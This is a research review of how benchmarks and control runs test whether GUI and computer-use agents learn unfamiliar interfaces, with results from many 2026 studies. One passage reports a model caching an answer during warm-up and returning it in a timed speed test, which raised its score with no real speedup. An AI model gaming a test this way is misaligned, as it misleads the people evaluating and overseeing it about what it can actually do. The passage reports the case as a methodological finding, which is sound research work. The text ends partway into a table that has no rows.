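Software updates and redesigns change interfaces without any effort from the tester, and users meet these changes in practice. TransBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers changes of version, platform and application. However, *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that TransBench mainly tests grounding on static screens, or finding the element that an instruction refers to. Like GUI-Perturbed, TransBench doesn't let the agent probe the interface.

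Tran and colleagues instead tested agents on 100 complete tasks, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m. They changed the app while keeping the instruction and the condition for success fixed. Eleven of the apps come from AndroidWorld, a popular benchmark on which recent agents score above 90%, and 41 are new apps of the same kinds. A program checks the final state of each app, so the grading does not depend on a model's judgement.

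With every app weighted equally, 11 agents completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Some of the strongest models had the largest drops. On the tasks taken from AndroidWorld, Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rate fell by 29.0 points in the new apps.

Memorised solutions to AndroidWorld's published tasks can't explain much of the gap. Tran and colleagues also wrote 52 new tasks, and across all 13 agents in the study the drop on these was 13.8 points, about the same as the 13.3 points on the published ones. Familiarity with the original apps might explain the gap, but the new apps may also be harder. People checked that every task could be done in every app, but that doesn't show that the apps are equally easy.

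Agents also gained little from being told what steps a task involves. For five of the agents, a separate model read the instruction and wrote a list of sub-goals that did not mention any particular app. The list raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. Tran and colleagues explain that sub-goals describe what to do but not where to find the controls. This fits the small gains Shi and colleagues got from written plans, and suggests that agents lack knowledge of the particular interface. The experiment compares performance across apps and not over time, so it cannot show whether an agent would acquire that knowledge with practice.

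Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed agents over time in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*. They first gave an agent the same tasks under four changed conditions: LibreOffice 26 (the latest version), LibreOffice 4 (which has a very different interface), Windows instead of Ubuntu, and a screen resolution of 1280 by 800. Success fell under these changes, by up to 51% of its original level.

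They then let agents practise with a method called ACuRL. The agent explores the program and looks through sample documents, and GPT-5 uses the record to write 256 practice tasks. An automatic judge grades the agent's attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights. The judge agreed with human graders on 93.7% of a sample of 288 runs. After each round, GPT-5 replaces tasks that the agent completes more than 70% of the time with harder ones, and breaks up those that it completes less than 30% of the time.

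Three rounds of this produced steady gains in programs that had not been altered:

| Model | Program it practised in | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Impress (slides) | 31.1% | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% | 18.3% | 20.5% | 28.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Calc (spreadsheets) | 15.3% | 16.2% | 19.5% | 24.2% |
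| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thunderbird (email) | 51.1% | 66.7% | 71.4% | 80.0% |

Practice also helped under the changed conditions. In Calc, three rounds raised success by up to 145% after either the move to Windows or a change of version, and by 77% at the lower resolution. These are relative gains. The two models completed only 6.5% and 15.3% of Calc tasks before anything changed, so more than doubling a reduced score may add only a few percentage points.

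All of this is cross-task learning, stored in the weights between episodes. Xue and colleagues tested each trained agent in all six programs, which makes it possible to check whether the agents learned the programs or became better at using computers in general. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 80.0% in Thunderbird after practising there and 68.9% after practising only in LibreOffice Writer. Practice in Writer alone therefore produced more than half of the 29-point gain that came from practising in Thunderbird. The remaining difference is less than two of the 15 Thunderbird tasks.

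In KAlgebra, however, UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached 28.0% after three rounds of practice in that program, but no more than 17.2% when it had practised for three rounds in any other program instead. This is decent evidence, entirely from real software, that the model learned something specific to KAlgebra.

### Exploring before the test

A person starting a job with unfamiliar software often gets time to explore it. A tester can likewise let an agent explore a program, then measure how well it uses what it found.

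The agent in *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches a program systematically. It lists the controls it can see and adds each one to a stack of things to try. It then takes the most recent item, restarts the program, replays the actions that lead to that point, and tries the next step. If this opens a menu or dialogue, the agent adds the new options to the stack. If it completes a useful function, the agent saves the sequence as a skill. It also records repeated failures. It then combines the saved skills into longer procedures. At test time, it can use these skills and can give up early on a task that depends on a function it never got to work.

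The accompanying benchmark, OSExpert-Eval, has 113 tasks in six environments, including LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the data visualisation program Tableau. On long tasks that combine several functions, existing agents reached about 10% at best, and the agent that had explored reached about 30%. But the improvement cannot all come from exploration, because Liu and colleagues also gave the agent a planner fine-tuned on its saved skills and a library of techniques for delicate actions, prepared in advance. To select an irregular shape in GIMP, for example, the agent could call an image-segmentation tool and click along the outline it returned. An agent with the same library but no exploration would be a better comparison than existing agents, which had neither.

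*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and stores everything it learns in an external memory. One agent proposes practice tasks, a second attempts them and writes notes, and a third inspects the program to check whether the attempt worked. The agents first explore many directions in parallel, then concentrate on difficult cases. The memory is read-only during the test, so it is easy to see what exploration contributed.

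The same system took the tests with and without this exploration:

| Benchmark | Measure | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, 82 offline tasks | Partial score | 71.97% | 78.98% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 82 offline tasks | Fully completed | 37.80% | 42.68% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 67 tasks | Partial score | 83.75% | 84.82% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 67 tasks | Fully completed | 49.25% | 50.75% |

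With exploration, the system completed four more tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and one more on Agents' Last Exam. For tasks without a finished exploration run, Zhu and colleagues kept the score from the system without exploration, so the averages may understate the effect of exploration on the tasks where it took place. The final partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, but the harness had almost matched that score before any exploration.

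However, Zhu and colleagues gave the test task's instruction to the agent that planned the practice, so the notes could describe how to do that task as well as how the program works. This is sensible preparation for real work, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the agent learned the program as a whole. The system also acts by writing short scripts instead of moving a mouse, so some of what it learned may concern files and commands that never appear on the screen.

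A smaller experiment on four OSWorld 2.0 tasks suggests which kind of exploration helps. The average partial score was 74.5% with both broad and deep exploration, 65.5% with broad exploration alone and 56.5% with deep exploration alone. On two of the four tasks, deep exploration alone did worse than no exploration. Notes from narrow practice can apparently mislead an agent, which would be hard to discover on an interface that contains only the property under test.

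### Where the gains come from

The main difficulty with all three designs is that nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training. Xue and colleagues describe KAlgebra and the astronomy program Celestia as likely unseen by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, because the model is older than the benchmark from which they took the tasks. That is a good reason to think the tasks were new, but both programs and their documentation had been public for many years. LibreOffice 4 had a different interface from the one in the standard test, but it dates from 2013, and a model could easily have seen it in old tutorials and screenshots.

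Practice in such a program may therefore draw on knowledge the model already had. If a few rounds of training make the model more likely to use facts from a manual in its earlier training data, its score rises just as it would if it had learned those facts by trial and error.

Natural changes also alter several things at once. Moving from Ubuntu to Windows changes the fonts and window frames as well as the file dialogues and shortcuts, and a new software version may restyle a menu and move its commands. An agent that recovers after practice may have learned to recognise the new icons or learned what the commands now do.

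In the resolution test, the spreadsheet program's functions stayed the same, but performance fell when the resolution changed. Practice then raised it by 77%, so agents can recover substantially even when they have nothing new to learn about what the commands do. Xue and colleagues also found that practice changed the first layer of the model's vision component more than its deeper layers, and they suggest that low-level perception needs the most adaptation in a new environment. How much a layer changes is only a rough guide to its effect on the score, but both findings suggest that some of the gains after a change of version or platform come from visual adaptation.

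Some researchers who favour realistic tests have responded by making part of the test artificial. OSExpert-Eval includes MiniWord, a word processor that Liu and colleagues designed with unusual layouts and icons to limit how much agents can rely on memorised conventions. This reduces the problem as long as the design stays out of training data.

### Whether randomised scores predict real learning

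The dispute would be much easier to settle with evidence that agents that do well on randomised interfaces also learn real programs faster. No published study appears to have compared the two in the same agents, so whether randomised tests measure a useful skill or an irrelevant one is still a guess.

Realism alone doesn't guarantee good predictions either. AndroidWorld and MemGUI-Bench both use Android apps, but GUI-Owl-7B does better than Agent-S2 on the first and worse on the second. GUI-Owl-7B scores 66.4% on AndroidWorld, against 54.3% for Agent-S2. On the first attempt at MemGUI-Bench, GUI-Owl-7B scores 6.2% and Agent-S2 scores 27.3%.

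A useful comparison would need to measure improvement in real software, such as the gain from a fixed amount of practice, and not just the final success rate. It would also need to control for general ability, because a stronger model will probably do better on both tests even if they have nothing else in common. Finally, it would need a fair number of agents. With 11, as in MemGUI-Bench, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily fail to detect a moderate relationship.

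## The case for judging improvement against control runs

Under the third approach, a rising score counts as learning only if the rise disappears when the tester removes or replaces what the agent retained. Suppose an agent wrote "export is under Share" in its notes after its first task in the drawing program, then finished the second task in half as many actions. To find out whether the note helped, the tester repeats the second task with the note deleted and everything else unchanged. If the agent needs just as few actions, the note made no difference.

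Let $S(m)$ be the agent's average score on a fixed set of tasks when it starts with retained material $m$. Let $\varnothing$ stand for an empty store and $m'$ for a store of the same size filled with something irrelevant. The tester then looks at two differences:

$$S(m)-S(\varnothing) \qquad\text{and}\qquad S(m)-S(m').$$

The first difference measures whether having the notes helped, and the second measures whether their particular content mattered. If any sensible-looking notes would have worked as well, the first difference is positive and the second is about zero.

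### Five other reasons for a rising score

The simplest alternative to learning as an explanation for an agent's improvement is that it had another try. Retries alone could account for Agent-S2's gain on MemGUI-Bench, and chance also affects comparisons that allow only one attempt. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, found that running the same coding task twice changed the outcome about one time in five. Renor's agent solved 29 of 48 tasks when its harness kept putting the latest finding back into the context, and 25 without this reminder. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -2.1 to +18.3 percentage points, so the four extra tasks may be due to chance. Selecting examples makes it harder to rule out chance. Zhu and colleagues describe a task on which their system's score rose from 0.40 to 0.80 with memory, but they point out that they selected such cases from past runs and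 did not match the random seeds.

A second explanation is more computation, since an agent with a memory often makes extra model calls or gets more practice. Equal time limits may not rule this out. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files between problems, while another started afresh every time. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work. But when Qin and colleagues matched the number of candidate solutions, the advantage shrank for every agent and nearly vanished for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final solutions on average.

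Notes also make the prompt longer, and extra text can change what a model does whatever the text is about. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a test of this in four environments. The experimenters split each run into copies when the harness first replaced the agent's context. One copy kept its memory files, one had them blanked, and one received files of similar length from a different task. Success fell by 14.1 points with blank files and by 11.5 points with the wrong ones, so the length of the files cannot explain most of their benefit.

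A similar check on GUI agents gave a less favourable result. *MementoGUI* (2026) scores how well a model's actions match those in recorded phone sessions. The small GUI model UI-Venus-1.5-8B scored 67.7 with only a record of the current task. Its score fell to 64.5 when a random past episode was added, and to 64.4 when the added episode was the top match from a standard similarity search. Past episodes helped only when a trained selector chose them, and even then the score rose only to 68.3. Without the random episodes, a reader might have blamed the search for finding bad matches, but the model did about as badly with episodes picked at random.

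Later tasks may also be easier than earlier ones. The second floor plan may have fewer layers than the first, or the export window may already be open. An agent could then do better on the second task without having learned anything. Comparing runs of the second task with and without notes avoids this problem, provided that both runs start from the same screen.

The last rival explanation for improvement is generic advice. A note such as "check every menu before giving up" could help even in a program the agent has never opened. To test for this, Qin and colleagues had agents write cards summarising their experiments, then gave later sessions cards from the same series of problems, cards from an unrelated series, or none. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final solutions by similar amounts. These agents had retained something useful, but apparently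 not knowledge of the particular problems.

### Four kinds of experience in Minecraft

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these controls in one experiment. It uses Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. An agent first practises on one task. The tester then resets the game world, empties the agent's inventory and gives it a related target task. Only its memory carries over, so the agent can't succeed by using an axe left over from practice.

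The agent has a language model that writes short plans and a separate controller that turns them into movements and clicks. Its memory holds a text record of the instruction, plan and outcome from each earlier stage. Before a new stage, the planner receives up to four records whose instructions share words with the new stage's instruction. During the target task, the agent can read this memory but not add to it.

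Each target task comes with four kinds of earlier experience:

- **None:** the agent has no practice records.
- **Related:** it practised a task with the same structure, such as making a wooden axe before the test asks for a wooden shovel.
- **Unrelated:** it practised collecting materials that the target doesn't need.
- **Shuffled:** it received the related practice tasks in reverse order.

The three kinds of practice lasted the same number of game steps. Song and colleagues repeated every condition with the same five random seeds and world. The table gives the average share of the target's stages that the agent completed.

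| Practice and target | Stages | None | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch planks, then acacia planks | 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden axe, then wooden shovel | 5 | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone pickaxe, then stone shovel | 8 | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience never beat having no experience, and on both tool tasks it did worse. A tester who compared it only with unrelated experience would have seen it win all three times, twice by a factor of two. The other two columns show that this result is no reason to believe the agent learned anything useful.

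The main reason for the lack of benefit is probably that the agent could barely play. On the stone shovel task, an agent with no experience averaged 15%, or 1.2 of the eight stages. Knowledge about stone tools is useless to an agent that rarely gets beyond collecting wood. Song and colleagues found the same bottleneck when they tested basic ability separately. In 42 attempts that included collecting wood, each of their three best configurations reached the plank stage 20 to 23 times, the stick stage at most 14 times and the crafting-table stage at most twice. Agents with a planner, like the one in the transfer test, generally did worse.

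The agent also had few successes to remember. It completed only 8% to 15% of the stages during related practice, so most of its records described failures. Shuffled practice should have taught it even less, because the number of timeouts implies that every shuffled episode ended at its first stage, where the agent was trying to make the finished product from an empty inventory. Yet the shuffled condition scored higher on all three targets, which suggests that the differences between the kinds of experience are mostly noise.

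Song and colleagues compared the related-experience condition with the average of the unrelated and shuffled conditions. For wood species, the difference was +5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -72 to +82, and it would have been -19 without one of the five seeds. The intervals were narrower for wooden tools (-15 to +15) and stone tools (-9.5 to +9.5), though scores on the stone shovel were so low that there was little room to see a difference. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the agent learned from practice, and only weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would.

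### The same detours with nothing kept

An agent that explores may improve because it happened to try better actions or because it remembered what its actions did. In *Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks such as finding a link behind one of several tabs. The page layouts recur across episodes, but details such as names and links change. An agent therefore benefits mostly from remembering how the page responds, which is closer to learning an interface than to remembering product prices.

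To use its memory, the agent has to decide when a page is "the same" as one it has seen before. Two tabs can look nearly identical and respond differently to the same click, so pooling experience from pages that look alike can mislead it. Zhang and colleagues compare pages by their responses instead. For pages $s$ and $t$, they calculate

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_k\left|\rho_k(s,a)-\rho_k(t,a)\right|+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\right].$$

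Here $a$ runs over the actions the agent has tried on both pages, and $\rho_k(s,a)$ is how often action $a$ on page $s$ led to outcome $k$, where the outcomes are success, failure and progress. $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution over groups of pages that followed the action. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.8. The memory merges pages that offer the same kinds of controls if $d$ is at most 0.30. It never merges two pages directly on this measure if there is no action the agent has tried on both. "Bisimulation" in the paper's title refers to treating states as equivalent when they respond alike.

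Each agent used the same unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, on ten tasks for 60 episodes each. In the first 20 episodes of each task, the agents with memory sometimes took a random detour from their preferred action. The control agent made the same detours and the same extra model calls, but kept nothing. The last 40 episodes of each task had no detours and supplied the scores:

| Agent | What it kept | Success |
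|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no detours | Nothing | 72.3% |
| Control agent, same detours | Nothing | 72.3% |
| Memory, pages merged by appearance | Past actions and results | 70.8% |
| Memory, pages merged by which pages tend to follow | Past actions and results | 72.8% |
| Memory, pages merged by response to actions | Past actions and results | 78.2% |

The control agent succeeded and failed on the same episodes as the basic agent, so the detours and extra calls changed no outcomes by themselves. The best memory added 24 successes in 400 episodes, a gain of 6 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.0). The other two memories serve as a second control. They also stored experience and could override the model's first choice, but they organised the experience differently and added almost no successes. Having a memory therefore can't explain the improvement by itself.

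Before the run, Zhang and colleagues predicted that the benefit would appear only on tasks with interchangeable containers such as tabs and menus. It did, and no memory changed any outcome on the remaining tasks. The gain is therefore less likely to be accidental, although one of the menu tasks got worse for reasons they could not identify. The main weakness is that they ran the whole experiment with a single seed. The interval reflects variation between episodes, but another seed could have produced different detours and filled the memory with different experience.

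### Retained lessons against retries

Another study on MiniWoB++ shows how much the choice of control can change the conclusion. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Direction, a method that stores lessons in adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. After a failure, the agent reviews its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. It trains a separate adapter on these examples and tries the task again. If that fails too, the agent removes the adapter and makes a final attempt with the original model. Self-Direction keeps the adapters in a library for later use.

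Kansal and colleagues tested the method on 100 tasks from four MiniWoB++ categories where the original model, Qwen3.6-27B, still had room to improve. The agent saw a text version of each page, without screenshots. It completed 42 tasks on its first attempt and 54 with the full Self-Direction loop. The original model completed 55 when given three independent attempts with nothing retained between them, so repeated attempts alone could account for the 12-point gain.

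Self-Direction also allows up to three attempts, so 55 is the right comparison. On these tasks, the lessons gave no immediate advantage over trying again. The two methods scored the same in three of the four categories and differed by one task in the fourth. Kansal and colleagues take the result as a sign that their method extends to browser tasks, but the data are equally consistent with the adapters having no effect.

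The lessons may still have been useful despite this result. A good adapter could keep the agent from failing the next time it meets the same task, whereas three fresh attempts give it nothing to reuse. The MiniWoB++ test did not include later attempts at the same tasks, so it could not measure this benefit.

Kansal and colleagues did run such a check elsewhere, on 185 web research, terminal and office-style tasks that the agent had previously failed. The agent faced each task three times, with up to two attempts each time. It succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks with Self-Direction and on 9.7% with ordinary retries. With the number of attempts matched, retention had a clear advantage. But the agent was repeating the same tasks, so the lessons may have been specific to them, and none of the tasks tested the use of a graphical interface.

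### Files as the only inheritance

A tester can also control where learning is stored. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and started every game with a fresh context. An agent could pass on only files it had written itself, such as Python programs, strategies and notes. After each round of training games, the same model reviewed the games and revised the files. It then played separate test games, whose moves and results it never saw while revising.

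In the harder of two chess conditions, each round had 16 training games, 12 test games against opponents of similar strength and 12 against a stronger one. Scores are percentages of the maximum points, with a win worth one point and a draw half. Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's score against opponents of similar strength rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five rounds. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from about zero to 36.9%. Several other models barely improved, and a few got worse.

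Agents that improved at one game did not always improve at another. Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex, a board game about connecting two sides, but its score at Go fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%. Gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller, although Fable 5 went from 0% to 50% against the strongest Go opponent.

Singh and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean how efficiently an agent turns experience into a better score. In its simplest form this is

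$$P=\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T},$$

where $S_0$ and $S_T$ are test scores before learning and after $T$ rounds, and $C_T$ is the cost of the training games and revisions. Their main figures use a fitted learning curve and stop near the point where it levels off. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest score. The rates can exceed 100 because an agent may spend far less than $1,000.

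The first test, before the agent has any files, acts as a control run for the later ones. Since the weights are fixed and the context is empty, a lasting improvement in chess has to come from the files. Improvement is harder to attribute in NetHack, a long dungeon game, because each round used ten new games that could have been easier or harder than the last ten. But all six agents played the same games. Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its average score, from about 2,000 to 6,000, while the others improved modestly or declined, so easier games alone can't explain its rise.

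The protocol does not show whether the agents needed the experience to improve. One Fable 5 agent wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, and kept improving it between games. It might have written much of the same engine with the same computing budget and no games. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of experience from that of the extra computation, and suggest a control in which agents revise their files without feedback from games.

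They also found that some agents hardly used what they had saved. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its files on about 98% of the moves where a file was relevant, compared with 2% to 6% for the four models that used theirs most. Deleting Luna's files would therefore probably make little difference, even if they contained excellent advice.

### Branching a run in the middle

The controls so far mostly concern what an agent carries from one episode to the next. To measure what it has learned within an episode, a tester can stop the episode halfway and continue it twice from the same point. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models on long programming tasks, such as speeding up software or training a better model.

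Near the middle of each run, they copied the agent's current solution. One continuation kept everything the agent had accumulated. The other started a new session with the same solution, but without the conversation, the notes or even the comments in the code. Li and colleagues then compared only the next version that each agent saved, because an agent that continued for longer could have rediscovered what they had erased. The gain from experience is

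$$\Delta S = S^{\text{exp}}-S^{\text{no exp}},$$

where scores run from 0 to 1.

Across 32 tasks, the average gain was positive for six of the seven models, ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. The average for Kimi-K2.7-Code was -0.013. Kimi did better with its experience on 17 tasks and worse on 10, but a few incomplete solutions scored zero and pulled its average down. In some runs, experience led an agent to stick with a wrong conclusion or keep refining a mediocre solution. A small average gain can therefore reflect a mix of useful and harmful experience.

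The same method would suit a GUI agent well. In the drawing program, the tester could copy the virtual machine after the agent has opened the File menu, found no export command and closed the menu. If the agent goes to the Share icon in the copy where it keeps its history, but reopens the File menu in the copy where its history is erased, the difference comes from what it saw. But erasing the history also removes facts about the work, such as which floor plan the agent has already checked, so a longer task would need a way to keep those facts while removing what the agent had learned about the interface.

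Li and colleagues also tested whether lessons from one task improved performance on another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained most, with its average score rising by 0.093. Its lessons were mainly about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes, and the number of runs scoring zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Generic advice can provide real benefits of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lessons had a more troubling effect on one task, in which the model was supposed to speed up a calculation. The model stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its best score by 0.620 without making the calculation any faster. Comparison with a control run without the lessons would correctly show that they raised the score, even though the agent had got better only at exploiting the test.

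### New knowledge or a reminder

Even when memory improves a score, the agent may not be using the fact that the tester has in mind. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examines this in models that control robots. In one set of tests, replacing a robot's memory with one containing a different fact changed 14.2% of outcomes. But replacing it with another memory containing the same fact changed 13.1%, and altering the original by the smallest possible numerical amount changed 11.9%. Most of the apparent effect of the different fact could therefore have come from disturbing the memory in any way. Replacement tests need a comparison that leaves the fact unchanged, or testers may mistake this sensitivity for use of the stored knowledge.

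A more basic limit is that even when control runs show that a note's content matters, they can't show whether it gave the agent new information or prompted it to use something it had learned in training. Suppose one agent has never encountered the drawing program and another was trained on its manual, but neither would try the Share icon from seeing the screen alone. Both succeed when given the note "export is under Share", and both fail when the note is deleted or replaced with one about printing. The control runs give identical results, although the note contained new information only for the first agent.

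This ambiguity affects several of the studies above. In Self-Direction, the model writes its own training examples without help from a stronger model, so an adapter may partly make existing knowledge easier to use. Fable 5's chess engine relied on looking ahead, a standard technique that was almost certainly in its training data. But after one game scored no points because it reached the test's limit of 300 half-moves, the agent changed its engine to value draws more as the limit approached, a rule that a chess manual would not contain.

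Whether an agent has learned a new fact or been reminded of one from training matters when it uses a program that was absent from its training data, because it then has nothing to recall. Someone who only wants the PDF may not care about the difference, since a reminder that works is as useful as a new fact. A control run can rule out recall only if training could not have supplied the answer, as when the location of the export command is drawn at random.

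## Whether agents adapt to hidden control rules within one episode

LatentGUIWorld, which Lu and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether an agent can learn how a mouse behaves while using it. The mouse's sensitivity or the location of a message varies between test cases, and the opening screen doesn't show it. The best general-purpose agents get full marks when the mouse works normally, but most of them fail nearly every time when it doesn't. These scores don't establish that the agents cannot learn a control law.

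### Three tasks in two versions

The benchmark has six tasks in three matched pairs, with 150 test episodes per task. Lu and colleagues sort the tasks by the least evidence an agent needs to choose the right action. At level $I_0$, the screen and general knowledge are enough. At $I_1$, a probe reveals the answer directly, such as resting the pointer on a button to bring up its name. At $I_2$, the agent has to relate what it did to what happened, because the screen after the probe isn't enough by itself.

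In Drag, the agent must put a solid coloured shape into the matching grey outline, with five to eight outlines on the screen. In the exocentric version ($I_0$), the agent uses an ordinary cursor and the shape follows it pixel for pixel. In the egocentric version ($I_2$), the pointer stays in the centre of the screen and moving the mouse shifts the view, as in a first-person video game. Here, a mouse movement of $\Delta u$ moves the held shape by $g\,\Delta u$, where the gain $g$ is between 0.5 and 0.8 in some episodes and between 1.2 and 1.5 in the others. If the outline is 200 pixels to the right and $g$ is 0.6, a 200-pixel mouse movement carries the shape only 120 pixels. An agent that has noticed this can divide the remaining 80 pixels by 0.6 and finish with one more movement of about 133 pixels.

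Ten-Choice shows ten identical icons, each hiding a message, and the instruction specifies which message to click. With an ordinary cursor, the agent only has to move onto an icon to read its message ($I_1$). The moving-view version keeps the hidden messages and adds a hidden gain in the same ranges as in Drag. To steer between icons efficiently, the agent has to work out how far the view shifts for a given movement ($I_2$).

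Rotation resembles the slider puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. The agent holds down the mouse button, turns part of a picture until it lines up with the rest, and releases the button. Only the first release counts. In the inner-ring version, the agent turns the part by moving the mouse horizontally, and in the outer-ring version, by dragging around a ring outside the picture. Both versions are at level $I_2$. Unlike the other tasks, Rotation hides the direction of the response as well as its size, so the part may turn in the opposite direction to the mouse movement.

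The table gives success rates for three general-purpose models and two that their developers trained for GUI work, Qwen-CUA and UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Agent | Drag, ordinary cursor | Drag, moving view | Ten-Choice, ordinary cursor | Ten-Choice, moving view | Rotation, inner ring | Rotation, outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 16.7% |
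| Kimi-K3 | 100.0% | 6.0% | 100.0% | 3.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-CUA | 99.3% | 0.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

No published results appear to cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The pairs are not perfectly matched. In 50 of the 150 moving-view Drag episodes, the outline is off-screen at the start, so the agent also has to find it. This difference can't explain the drop, because Astra succeeded in only three of the 150 episodes and so failed at least 97 of the 100 in which the outline starts on-screen.

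### Which failures are informative

A drop between the two versions is most informative for agents that can do the ordinary one. UI-TARS-1.5-7B placed the shape in about a third of the ordinary Drag episodes, so its fall to zero could have many causes. EvoCUA-32B, another GUI model, scored only 7.3% with the ordinary cursor, so its score could barely fall. Qwen-CUA gives clearer evidence because its score fell from 99.3% to 0.7%.

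On ordinary Ten-Choice, five of the six GUI-specialised agents scored between 8.0% and 14.7%, about the 10% expected from clicking an icon at random. The task only required them to move the pointer and read. Because they failed at something more basic than what hidden gains are meant to test, their scores on the moving-view version add little information.

Rotation has no ordinary version in which the mouse turns the picture by a known amount. Claude Opus 5 lined up the picture 32.7% of the time, but we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the hidden gain and how much from judging angles and letting go at the right moment. The two rotation versions differ only in where the agent drags. Astra, Opus 5, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all did worse on the outer ring, so the shape of the movement affects their performance even when the hidden property is of the same kind.

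Comparisons between models are less safe, because they worked through different tools. All had up to 12 responses per episode, but what fitted into a response varied:

- **GPT-6 Astra** wrote code in a running Python session that could move the mouse and take screenshots, with several actions in one response if it chose.
- **Claude Opus 5** used Anthropic's own computer-use tools, and asking for a screenshot could use up a response.
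- **Kimi-K3** got one action per response and a new screenshot after each, and its prompt told it to check the screen while holding a drag.

The action limit may explain part of Astra's lead over Kimi-K3. If Kimi-K3 needed two movements to reach each icon in moving-view Ten-Choice, it could examine five icons before its click and would find the right message about half the time. Its actual score was 3.3%, so the action limit wasn't its main problem.

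This 3.3% and the 1.3% scores of Opus 5 and Qwen-CUA are also below the 10% that an agent would get by clicking an icon at random. In most episodes these agents presumably clicked on empty space or ran out of responses. An agent that sees an icon 300 pixels to the left and clicks there, as it would on a normal screen, shifts the view by between 150 and 450 pixels. Because no episode has a gain between 0.8 and 1.2, the pointer always ends up at least 60 pixels from the icon's centre. An agent that keeps treating the pointer as an ordinary cursor never gets to read the messages.

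Astra's results also support this. It completed 65.3% of the inner-ring episodes in Rotation, where both the size and the direction of the response vary, but only 2.0% of the moving-view Drag episodes, where the direction is always normal. Astra more likely struggled with Drag because it often didn't recognise that the view was moving than because of hidden gains in general, which should have made Rotation the harder task. However, Drag also involves more steps, since the agent has to find the shape and pick it up before placing it.

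Other agents show similar habits. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its model, which plays video games with mouse and keyboard, tended after initial training to press keys that were common in the training data. It might press Space to jump even when the prompt gave the Up arrow as the jump key. That model had the correct rule in its prompt, whereas an agent in LatentGUIWorld has to discover from the screen that its usual rule doesn't hold.

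Lu and colleagues inspected some of the failed runs. In Rotation, agents sometimes pressed, moved and released in a single drag command, so they couldn't see how the picture responded before letting go. In moving-view Drag, some moved towards the shape and pressed the button without checking whether the pointer was on it. The stronger agents sometimes held the button, watched the picture turn and adjusted. Even then they could fail to stop at the right point, and Astra sometimes lined up the picture but then kept moving and spoiled it. An agent that fails this way may have learned something about the control law, but the grader still counts the run as a failure.

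### Telling the agent what to expect

Lu and colleagues use a definition of a hidden property that assumes the agent doesn't know only the property's current value, but the task instructions don't guarantee this. Both versions of Drag come with the same sentence about placing the shape in its outline, and neither mentions a moving view. The agent therefore has to find out both what kind of mouse it has and the gain.

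Lu and colleagues tested how much a hint would help by adding two sentences to Astra's instructions. The first told Astra to explore before trying the task, and the second told it that the control was egocentric. They ran the first 50 episodes of each moving-view task with and without these sentences, changing nothing else.

| Moving-view task | Original instruction | With both sentences added |
|---|---|---|
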